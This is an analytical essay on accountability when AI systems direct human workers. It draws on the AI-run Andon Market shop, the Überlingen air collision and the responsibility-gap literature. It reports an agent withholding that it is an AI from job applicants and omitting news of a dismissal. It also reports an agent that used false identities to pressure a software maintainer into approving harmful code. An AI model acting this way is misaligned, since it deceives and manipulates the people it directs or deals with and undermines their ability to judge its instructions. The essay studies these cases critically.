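# Accountability and auditability of AI systems that direct human operators

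## People who carry out an AI system's plans

A directing system is an AI system that gives people instructions they follow as part of their job. The software works out a plan, or the next step of one, and people carry it out, for example by stocking shelves, painting a wall or delivering a parcel. Ride-hailing apps have directed drivers to pick-up points for more than a decade, and warehouse software has set the order in which workers collect goods for even longer. More recently, a few companies have given general-purpose language models a goal, some money and wide freedom in what they ask of people. When something goes wrong, it can be hard to settle who must answer for the result (accountability) and whether an outsider could establish what happened (auditability).

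### The parties, and what passes between them

The arrangement has three parties. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the directing system into use and sets its goal. The directing system turns that goal into instructions. The operator is the person who carries out the instructions, not the company that runs the software. The developer, the organisation that built or trained the system, is less directly involved. An instruction is a message telling an operator to do something, and it differs from advice because ignoring it has consequences for the operator, such as lost pay, a bad rating or eventually dismissal.

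Software can advise people, make decisions about them or instruct them, and discussions of "AI bosses" often conflate the three. A manager who asks a chatbot whether to dismiss someone, a habit Gilman (2025) wrote about in Fortune, is getting advice. The manager can ignore the advice without penalty, and is still the one who decides if they follow it.

A system decides about a person when its output changes that person's situation and nobody chooses the change. The Conversation recounts how a worker named Diallo lost his job after his previous manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Automated systems then went into action, and his managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it. The software was old-fashioned and contained no AI, so even simple software can make decisions that nobody can explain.

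A program's role can shift between helping people and deciding for them. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that at one point caught about 70% of the Wikipedia edits identified as vandalism. Unlike a spell-checker, which a writer can ignore, ClueBot evaluated people's edits and sometimes overruled them. Contributors objected, and its developers responded by refining the rules, limiting the bot's authority and creating formal ways to challenge its judgments.

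When an AI system instructs a human operator, the operator carries out the act, often under their own name, but the system's plan determines its purpose. If the plan specifies the wrong wall, the painter is still the person who paints it. The operator is subject to the system's power and is also the human closest to any effects on customers and bystanders. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke have likened this arrangement to a minotaur, with a machine's head on a human body. The operator is therefore easy to blame, often unfairly, since they may have known very little about the plan.

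### Andon Market

A shop in San Francisco offers the best-documented example so far of a language model directing employees. Andon Labs, the startup behind it, tests whether AI agents (language models with tools and a task to pursue over a long period) can run real ventures. It began with vending machines. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies, and agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. An agent could ask Andon Labs for help with restocking and other physical tasks, which the experimenters themselves might then do for a fee.

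The San Francisco shop put strangers in the position of carrying out an AI agent's plans. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an agent they called Luna. They told it to turn a profit. The only other instruction was to keep spending under $100,000, according to SFist (2026), and the founders did not expect the business to be lucrative. They said they wanted to see, under controlled conditions, what happens when an AI agent manages people, before the practice becomes widespread.

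Luna had the tools an ordinary shop manager would need to work from another city. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the store's website under Luna's name, lists the bank account, procurement, inventory and sales data, email, the messaging service Slack, a phone system, the website, social media, hiring and scheduling. Luna could also watch the shop through security cameras. It referred what it could not handle to "the Board", apparently its name for its overseers at Andon Labs. According to the post, Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, made art consignment deals and changed the staff schedule without a human approving any of it first. This is the system's own account of its independence and deserves some caution, because the post was a reply to sceptics who had asked for logs separating human decisions from AI decisions, and it gave them examples instead.

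Luna could not place goods on shelves, unlock the door or guard against shoplifters, so it hired people to do so. It posted the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that some applicants received an offer after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and that Luna turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience. Luna did not always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked directly. It explained that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because this would confuse candidates and put good ones off. That makes sense as a recruiting tactic, but it means that Luna sometimes put the shop's goal ahead of telling its future human operators a fact that might have changed their minds about the job.

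The Times counted three employees, one paid $24 an hour and two paid $22. Luna answered ten questions from the newspaper by email, attributing the pay difference to experience but not explaining why the jobs came without benefits. Andon Labs, rather than Luna, is the workers' formal employer, and they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's assurance that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", which the company qualified with "For now."

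Luna gave staff their day-to-day instructions over Slack. One employee told the Times that Luna checked in often and used a kind tone, though he found its choice of stock erratic. Luna filled the shop with candles, and it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. Later scheduling errors kept the shop shut for three days in a row. By late April the store had lost $13,000.

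A smaller failure shows more clearly how taking instructions affects a worker. Two doctors, John Torous and Jill Noorily, visited the shop in June and tried to buy something, according to The Next Web. Customers order by speaking to Luna on a wired telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or a payment app because no one had authorised them to. Completing the purchase took about two weeks of emails, with broken payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

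### The dismissal

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, the first time to its knowledge that an AI boss had done so. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which relays a report in Time, dates the dismissal to July. The case was new because a large language model was in the manager's role. People had already lost jobs because of software, especially temporary workers under algorithmic management, as Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека* notes.

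Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes the store's logs at length, and they show a slower and more human process than the announcement suggests. Early on, Andon Labs asked Luna whether the store had basic workplace rules. It had none, so Luna wrote a full handbook. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within a rolling 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning could lead to reduced hours or termination. The handbook then went unused because Luna did not look it up. A language model works from a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that runs for months has to store the rest and look it up again.

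One employee began to arrive late almost every day, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday when they were working alone. Andon Labs counts 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts. Luna excused each one at the time. When the employee wrote that they would be in at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem because the first hour was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08. TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

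Andon Labs then asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning and a coaching conversation rather than termination, because there was "no prior formal step on file". It added that it was ready to go further if the lab saw a cause that Luna was giving too little weight. A staff member replied that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline. According to logs cited by Time, the staff member added, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Petersson later acknowledged to Time that this was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted. Luna recommended parting ways with the employee only after that exchange. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

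In the terms set out above, Luna advised and Andon Labs decided. Luna's superior at the company already leaned towards dismissal when asking for the system's view, gave it a fact it could not check, and hinted at the answer, which Luna then gave. Andon Labs was fairly open about this. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), it called the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". The company also replayed the scenario with other models and said that the most advanced would have reached the same conclusion, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replay included the leading question, it measured how readily models follow a superior's hint at least as much as how they judge an employee.

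When the same employee messaged during a shift to say they were heading out, Luna answered, "STOP, please do not leave." It said they were the only person working and the store could not be left unattended with customers inside. It told them to turn around if they had already stepped out, and promised to handle remotely whatever they needed. Luna then checked the front-door camera, found the shop empty with the "open" sign lit, and told the Board that the incident "reinforces the separation already greenlit". The dismissal therefore already had approval when Luna told the employee to come back. Luna's message gave good reasons that the employee could follow, but it did not mention the dismissal, which would have mattered most to them.

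The reports disagree on several points. Andon Labs counts 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, whereas Minval Politika's *ИИ-модель впервые уволила человека* reports that the employee was late for or absent from 17. Andon Labs states that Luna was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that the April reports give for the opening, and probably repeated the older detail. It also reports that Luna issued progressive warnings for months before the recommendation. That is hard to reconcile with the log, which is the better evidence and in which Luna remarked that no formal step was on file. The dismissed employee's account is missing. According to Profile, the person did not answer Time's request for comment and remains unnamed by agreement with Andon Labs.

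Petersson said in defence that a human manager would have acted much sooner. A colleague of the dismissed worker agreed, and also told Time that he hoped AI managers would not become common. One employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity", while Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports workers calling it "nauseating and disgusting". After five months, the store's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186.

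### How much of the plan the operator sees

The staff of Andon Market knew a lot for people who work under software. They worked in the shop that the plan covered, could read about Luna's goal in the newspapers, and could ask Luna questions. Such knowledge was also useful at Andon Labs' later café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of Mona, the agent in charge there, which ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf for the strangest orders. The staff could catch the error with the eggs because they understood what the eggs were for and knew the kitchen better than Mona did.

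A warehouse picker with a handheld scanner has a much narrower view. The screen shows an aisle, a shelf and a quantity, then the next location after a successful scan. The picker can check whether the item is on the shelf, but not whether the route makes sense, because that depends on other pickers, other orders and delivery times that the screen doesn't show. Even so, the picker knows the employer, the building and roughly what the work is for.

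On marketplaces such as RentAHuman, software agents post tasks for strangers. Someone who accepts a paid errand to collect a parcel or photograph a building entrance may understand the instruction but not know its purpose, the other steps in the plan or who set the goal. Each step can look harmless to the operator who performs it even when the plan as a whole is harmful, and common sense won't reveal the harm if the operator cannot tell what the task is part of.

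### Accountability, auditability and auditing

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and much later work uses his definition. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator, a professional body or a manager. The definition requires all of these parts, so it excludes publicity, where an actor explains itself to people with no power to judge, and punishment without a chance to explain.

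In the post on the store's website, Luna claims to own the outcomes: "If this store fails, it's my failure". That claim meets only part of the definition. Luna can produce explanations, and customers, reporters and the Board can question them, but Luna doesn't bear the consequences. The lease, the money and the employment contracts all belong to Andon Labs, so the company would bear any loss or legal claim. Andon Labs can replace the model behind Luna, and seems to have done so between April and July, but that is closer to changing a supplier than to holding someone to account. The operators, however, were fully accountable. They reported to Luna, it could watch them on camera, and one of them lost a job.

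Andon Labs itself can be an actor in Bovens's sense, answerable to a labour authority or a court, and anyone who wanted to hold it to account would first need the facts. A system is auditable if an outsider can establish what happened, under which rules, and who is answerable. Auditing is the work of finding this out, and even months of it may yield little if the system kept no records. Excellent records may also go unexamined. Neither auditability nor auditing amounts to accountability, because a report that sets out exactly who did what may change nothing if no forum with power over the actor takes it up.

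Andon Market was unusually well documented. The founders told the Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* that they were "monitoring every interaction, analyzing the traces", and the leading question is known only because of those logs. But the company that holds the logs is also the deployer, the legal employer and the reviewer of the dismissal, and the public sees only what the company or a journalist chooses to quote. The logs also omit important evidence. Luna moved from a warning to a dismissal because it learned of conversations that had happened offline. Its records contain only a staff member's statement that these took place, so an auditor would have to ask the people concerned.

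Without that kind of access, a simplified account prevails. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026). Its AI-generated summary, which does not represent the OECD's official views, states that the AI fired the employee but does not mention the staff member who asked the question or the people who reviewed the answer.

Andon Market was a mild case. The employer was identifiable, the pay was guaranteed, the lab was watching, and most of the instructions were about candles. The difficulties grow as each of those conditions is removed. If an instructed person harms a third party, it is unclear how to divide blame between that person, the system that planned the act and the deployer that set the goal. It is also unclear whether a system that can bear no consequences has any authority of its own to give orders, or only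 passes on that of the company behind it. An outsider needs records, and has to know whether the reasons in them actually produced the instruction. The operator needs some way to question or refuse an instruction without losing a week's pay. A deployer that calls the arrangement human-controlled has to say which human it means, since the operators take orders from the system and the people in charge may see only the results. All of this is harder when the system gives no reasons for an instruction, or when the operator asks why and it gives a different reason from the one it has.

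## Terse, opaque, evasive and deceptive instructions

Operators can lack a reliable reason for an instruction in several ways, and asking for one helps only in some cases. A terse instruction gives the task but not the reason. For example, a directing system may send a painter only the message "repaint the north wall", but may be able to give the full reason, such as a tenant's complaint about damp, as soon as the painter asks.

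An instruction is opaque when nobody can explain its real grounds in terms the operator could follow. Suppose the system chose the north wall because a statistical model scored it slightly higher than the south wall, and the score came from thousands of small numerical adjustments that a painter wouldn't recognise as reasons. Asking why, however often, wouldn't get the painter a useful answer. Opacity depends on the listener and the time available, since an engineer with a few hours to spare might follow an explanation that means nothing to a painter in the middle of a job.

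An answer is evasive if the system has the information the operator asked for but avoids giving it. If the painter asks why the north wall needs repainting and the system replies that regular painting protects buildings, the reply is evasive, because the system has the complaint about damp on file. A system that openly evades the question by saying "I can't tell you that" also withholds the reason, but the painter at least learns that a reason exists and can ask someone else. An evasive answer requires a question. Luna's failure to tell job applicants that it was an AI was therefore an omission rather than an evasion, at least towards those who never asked.

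An instruction is deceptive if the system gives a false reason for it and has information showing that the reason is false. "The landlord wants it done" would be deceptive if the system had information that the landlord had never mentioned the wall. A false reason that the system gives by mistake is not deceptive under this definition, though it may mislead the painter just as badly.

These properties can occur separately or together. An opaque instruction can be very long, for example if it comes with a page of scores. A deceptive instruction may look like the best explained, because its explanation was made up to be convincing. If an instruction is opaque, "I can't explain this one" is an honest answer and withholds nothing. But a language model will usually produce a fluent reason when an operator asks for one, and researchers have to test by experiment whether that reason is faithful,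 meaning that it matches what actually produced the instruction.

### Collision avoidance in airliners

The best case for terse instructions comes from TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, a computer on board an airliner that orders the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It contains no AI in the modern sense, but it instructs people who must act at once, and investigators have studied its worst failure in detail.

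According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident bureau's official account of that failure, TCAS works independently of equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with data such as altitude. Every second, it uses the replies to calculate where each aircraft will come closest and how soon. At cruising height, when the closest approach is 48 seconds away, a synthetic voice calls "traffic, traffic" to prompt the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare to manoeuvre. At 35 seconds, the voice calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend".

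Aviation documents call this second message a resolution advisory, but it is an instruction. The pilot has five seconds to begin the manoeuvre and must reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend". A cockpit display shows the position and relative height of the other aircraft, and a green band marks the vertical speed the pilot should reach. The pilots get no explanation of why they should climb rather than descend, and they do not see the computers coordinate.

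The reason for a TCAS instruction is usually simple. In the 2002 collision, the aircraft were about 50 feet apart in height before the emergency began. TCAS told the lower one to descend and the higher one to climb because this kept their paths from crossing. Any pilot could follow that explanation, so the instruction was terse without being opaque. But a pilot does not have time to ask for the explanation, consider it and then manoeuvre. BFU argued that checking an advisory with a controller, or against other instruments, would defeat the purpose of the system. It accepted that the pilot should have the final decision in principle, but added that he had "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

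### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Air traffic controllers in Zurich were responsible for both.

Only one controller was working because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. The controller on duty had no visual warning of conflicts because of technical work on the radar system, and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres were out of service. He was also handling a delayed Airbus on a different radio frequency, so he had to move between two workstations. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an automatic warning about two minutes before the collision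 and tried eleven times to reach Zurich by phone.

Both crews heard the TCAS alert "traffic, traffic" 50 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had finally noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend quickly and mentioned crossing traffic. The senior pilot, an instructor in the right-hand seat, ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking. Just as the controller's message ended, TCAS issued "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing.

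The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and the captain had switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and was descending at the required rate after twelve. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, though the cockpit recorder captured a short disagreement. The copilot said of TCAS, "It says climb", the senior pilot answered, "He is guiding us down", and the copilot asked, "Descend?" The discussion ended when the controller, who had received no reply to his first message, repeated it. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, and the senior pilot appears to have searched the wrong part of the sky.

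Both aircraft were now descending at almost the same rate. The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller had turned back to the Airbus and did not hear it. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to increase their climb, and the copilot again pointed out that the instruction was to climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

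An instruction can come with a correct reason and still be dangerous if the person giving it lacks some other fact. The controller correctly cited crossing traffic as the reason for his instruction, but the crew should have followed TCAS, which gave no reason. According to BFU, the controller's two references to the traffic made his instruction seem more necessary to the crew. He did not know that TCAS had intervened, and his radar picture did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

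Knowing that the Boeing's crew had received the opposite advisory would have helped the Tupolev's crew most. The BFU suggested that the senior pilot may not have known TCAS well enough to expect this. He may also have trusted controllers more, or doubted that TCAS could override them. The investigators could not determine which of these explained his decision, or whether several did. They found that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The danger arose because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

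### The priority rule

The rules in force in 2002 did not make clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, described TCAS advisories as assistance to pilots and left captains free to use their own judgement. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's operating manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. A pilot could have found support in the manual for following either one. BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich.

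Earlier, in January 2001, two wide-bodied aircraft with the same type of equipment had nearly collided over Japan, injuring passengers and crew. In a letter dated 30 August 2002, ICAO (2002) cited both events and asked governments to take urgent action on their aviation documents and to stress that pilots should follow the advisory, because the controller might not know that it existed. ICAO (2003) later explained that in both events a controller's instruction conflicted with the advisory and a crew manoeuvred against the advisory.

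In October the BFU recommended making this a requirement. The procedure in ICAO (2003) requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence. Pilots under British rules have the same duty today under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

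### Why pilots can accept an unexplained command

The priority rule makes sense only because TCAS has a narrow task and specialists have already examined its method, so the pilot doesn't have to judge it during the emergency. TCAS deals with a single danger, gives only vertical instructions, and has authority over the flight path only briefly, announcing "clear of conflict" once the danger has passed. Such a system is much easier to test in advance than one that can issue any kind of instruction. International standards for this equipment existed well before the accident, and both aircraft had certificates for their installations.

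Training gives pilots much of the explanation that the message leaves out. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a theoretical course but had no simulator training and, according to their airline, had never faced a real TCAS event. The UK CAA's guidance for operators, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, attributes several problems from the system's introduction to deficient crew training. After the collision, ICAO (2003) reported that it had amended its requirements for operators to include collision-avoidance policy and training, effective from November 2003.

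Recording an instruction lets others check it afterwards. Impact and fire destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but each computer stores data about the other aircraft, so the investigators recovered the Boeing's altitudes and advisories from the Tupolev's damaged memory chip. From this and the voice recordings, they established to the second what each crew received and how it responded. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that pilots report TCAS events and that airlines analyse the reports and use routine flight data to follow up advisories. The pilot goes half a minute without being given a reason, but can study the system's logic beforehand and learn the facts of the case afterwards.

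Terse instructions have drawbacks even under these conditions. TCAS could reverse an advisory if a crew flew the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both aircraft were descending together, so they never met that condition. The controller received no automatic message about the advisories, and BFU recommended that ICAO develop one. Although an instruction may need to be short for the pilot who carries it out, other people whose decisions affect the result may need to know about it.

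TCAS is a poor precedent for most directing systems. An AI agent that runs a shop has a much wider task, which nobody could test as thoroughly in advance, and its staff take no course on how it chooses its instructions. It also has much less need to be brief, because an employee told to move a display of candles can wait a minute for an answer.

### Military orders, trade secrets and false identities

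Suppose an officer orders a platoon to hold a bridge until six in the morning and tells them nothing else. The order is terse. Another unit will need the bridge during the night, and any soldier could understand that reason, so the order is not opaque. The officer withholds the reason because the enemy might capture and question one of the soldiers. If a soldier asks and the officer answers, "You don't need to know", the answer is evasive under the definition above, though openly so. It may well be justified, since calling an answer evasive doesn't imply that there was no good reason to withhold the information.

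An officer further down the chain of command may not know the reason either. The officer can then honestly say "They haven't told me," and the soldier would have to ask someone higher up. The same can happen with a directing system if the deployer gives it a task but withholds the purpose. Military secrecy of this kind is also usually temporary. Once the other unit has crossed the bridge, the officer can usually explain the order, and a superior can examine whether it was sensible.

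Claims of trade secrecy are harder to assess. A delivery driver might ask why an app has sent them on a long detour, and the company might reply that its routing method is a trade secret. If the system chose the detour because a road was closed, the company could say so without revealing anything about its method, so the trade secret is a poor excuse for an evasive answer. If nobody at the company can say why the system chose the detour, the instruction is opaque and the company has no explanation to keep secret. If the company knows this, its answer is deceptive, because it implies that the company is withholding an explanation.

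The driver hears the same words in both cases and cannot tell them apart. An outsider with access to the system might be able to, and could check the company's claim without making the method public. The secrecy also serves different interests. The officer hides the plan from an enemy, which may make the soldiers safer, while the company may be hiding its method not only from competitors but also from the driver, whose working time and pay depend on it.

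*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an AI agent that used false identities during cyber tests in July 2026 to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve harmful code. The maintainer refused. The maintainer did not work for the agent, so this was pressure rather than an instruction in the strict sense, but the same method could work on an operator. A person who would question a message from an unknown program may act on it at once if it appears to come from several colleagues. The definition of a deceptive instruction should therefore include false claims about who is giving it or who supports it, as well as false claims about why it is given.

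### When it is worth asking why

A small decision model with invented numbers illustrates how much an operator loses when answers are evasive. An instruction is harmful with probability p. Complying gains the operator G if the instruction is sound and loses L if it is harmful. Asking why takes away c, in time or annoyance, and exposes a harmful instruction with probability d. Refusing is worth nothing in either case. Here, G is 100, L is 5,000, p is 1%, c is 5 and d is 0.8.

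| The operator's choice | Expected value | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Comply at once | (1 − p)G − pL | 99 − 50 = 49 |
| Ask, and comply unless the answer exposes harm | (1 − p)G − p(1 − d)L − c | 99 − 10 − 5 = 84 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than complying at once by pdL − c, so it is worthwhile whenever pdL is greater than c. Here pdL is 40 and asking costs 5, so asking is better by 35. If d fell below 0.1, asking would no longer be worthwhile, because the answers would expose too few harmful instructions to justify the question.

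If the system is always evasive, d falls to zero and asking is worth 44, which is less than complying without a question. The operator can then only obey or refuse, and refusing is better once p exceeds G/(G + L), or about 2%. With useful answers, the operator can ask and go ahead at any risk up to about 8.6%. Evasive answers can therefore hurt the deployer too, because a careful operator will refuse many sound instructions that they would have followed after an honest answer.

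Deception can do more damage than evasion because it can lead an operator to do something they would otherwise have refused to do. Suppose p is 3%. An operator who gets no useful answer should refuse, and loses only the cost of asking. If a false reason persuades them to comply, the expected value is −53, before subtracting the cost of asking.

The model's assumption that an evasive answer contains no information is often wrong. Suppose the system evades questions about 90% of harmful instructions but only 10% of sound ones. An evasive answer then raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 8%, and the operator should refuse the instruction. But if the system treats every question as a request for a trade secret, its answers are the same for sound and harmful instructions, and the operator learns nothing from them.

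Some other assumptions also fail in practice. The model assumes the operator knows p, but someone doing a single errand for an unknown client has little basis for estimating it. It treats the cost of asking as fixed, whereas in a cockpit a question may use up the time needed to avoid a collision. It also treats each instruction as sound or harmful by itself, but at Überlingen, whether it was safe to descend depended on what the other crew was doing.

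Operators usually lose something by refusing, too. If they lose 100, perhaps in pay, the threshold above which refusing is better for them rises from about 2% to about 4%. The person who decides whether to ask also may not be the one who suffers the harm. If the operator bears only a twentieth of the loss and other people bear the rest, the operator's expected benefit from asking falls to 2, which is less than the 5 they lose by asking. An operator who considers only their own interests will therefore comply without asking, even though asking would be far better for everyone combined.

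## Who is responsible for what an instructed person does

When an operator follows a harmful instruction, their responsibility for the harm usually depends on whether they could have acted differently (control) and whether they knew the facts that made the act harmful (knowledge). A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has control but does not know the drug is wrong. A passenger who sees the driver fall asleep but cannot reach the wheel lacks control. Most people would excuse them both, unless the nurse had a reason to check the bottle and could easily have discovered the error.

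The law sets similar conditions for responsibility. Criminal liability normally requires a guilty mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, and civil liability often depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. An operator who takes instructions from software may fully control their movements and still know almost nothing about what those movements are for.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

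Machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody meets both conditions, as Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap*. He began with ordinary objects. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how a candle behaves. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that. The manual of a more complicated machine tells the user what it will do, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

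1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes its own rules, so its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. The person using the machine cannot predict this either, and often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast or has information that the person lacks.
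4. For some of what these machines do, therefore, nobody has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
5. Society will not give the machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.
6. Society must therefore either blame people unjustly or face a responsibility gap.

One of his examples is a group of lifts in an office tower that learn from the flow of passengers. They leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall, but this doesn't guarantee a short wait on any particular afternoon. Because the lifts learn by trial and error, nobody can remove all the errors in advance.

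In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) describes an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, an act for which somebody plainly ought to be held responsible. The aircraft identifies the soldiers correctly, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it, as an artillery officer does when firing shells that may land off target. But as the machine makes more of its own choices, the comparison with shells gets weaker, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer.

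Sparrow compared highly autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be responsible themselves. He argued that nobody may fight with a weapon unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that deploying these weapons would be unethical. His argument depends on how independent the machine is, and he accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still similar to other long-range weapons that can go astray.

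### An operator without the plan and a deployer without the steps

Suppose a property company tells a directing system to cut the cost of maintaining its buildings. The system tells one operator to switch off a building's fire alarm for two hours so that an engineer can replace a sensor. It tells a roofer to seal a leak with a gas torch during the same two hours. Either instruction would have been reasonable without the other, but the roof catches fire, no alarm sounds, and the smoke injures a tenant.

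The machines in Matthias's examples act by themselves, whereas here two people acted. They had control, since either could have refused, but they lacked knowledge. The first operator did not know about the torch, the roofer did not know about the alarm, and neither could have learned of the danger by reading their own instruction more carefully. The company had chosen the goal but had not seen the two instructions together.

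| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Could refuse the act | Knew their own instruction, but not the rest of the plan |
| Deployer | Chose the goal and the limits, and could stop using the system | Knew the goal and the usual dangers of building work, but not the steps |
| Developer | Shaped how the system plans in general | Knew its general weaknesses, but nothing about this building |
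| Directing system | Chose the steps | Had both instructions on file, but nobody can meaningfully blame it |

The deployer's ignorance is harder to excuse than the operators' because the company could have looked at the schedule, while the operators had no access to it. The company could also have prohibited work with open flames while an alarm was off. A deployer that sets a goal and never examines the steps has chosen not to know them. The company is therefore responsible for its carelessness, though not as it would be if it had planned the fire.

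If the company was careful, there is a gap in responsibility. Suppose it did prohibit open flames while the alarm was off, tested the system thoroughly, and had no reason to expect that the system would one day record a gas torch as a cold tool. Everyone then has a reasonable excuse for what put the tenant in hospital. Such cases are probably rarer than Matthias's argument suggests, because deployers could usually do more to prevent harm than they do. The dismissal at Andon Market left no such gap, because people at the lab reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out.

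Sparrow discussed a problem similar to the operator's, using the example of fighter pilots. He described research into software that would interpret radar data and show the pilot icons marking other aircraft as friends or enemies. The pilot would still decide whether to fire, but in seconds and based on those icons. Sparrow asked whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the software marked a friendly aircraft as an enemy. He thought the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision, because someone must still answer for the information behind it.

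### The case against responsibility gaps

Several philosophers disagree with these arguments. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that includes asking for reasons, blaming and demanding changes, and that it can adapt to new technology. It may already be adapting. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) cites experiments in which people attributed responsibility to AI systems, though less than to humans. But the practice can adapt badly. People who want somebody to blame for the fire may agree on the roofer even if that is unfair, and blaming the software instead would not get the tenant's medical bills paid.

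Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) disputes the claim that commanders lack control. It argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm even without choosing its targets, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The property company was in command in this sense, since it could have limited the system or not used it at all. One reply is that a human subordinate can recognise and refuse an unlawful order, and shares the responsibility if they don't, whereas software can't share it. Another is that being in command provides control but not knowledge. Himmelreich's argument is a strong one for holding a careless deployer responsible, but it doesn't settle whether a deployer who took care is also responsible.

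In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asked those who believe in responsibility gaps to say more precisely when the gaps occur and why they matter. One of Matthias's examples shows why this is hard. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Matthias treated this as an ordinary accident, but he treated the same fall as a problem once the vehicle steers itself by what it has learned. Those who believe in responsibility gaps have to explain the difference, because a harm that nobody is responsible for is a gap only if someone ought to answer for it.

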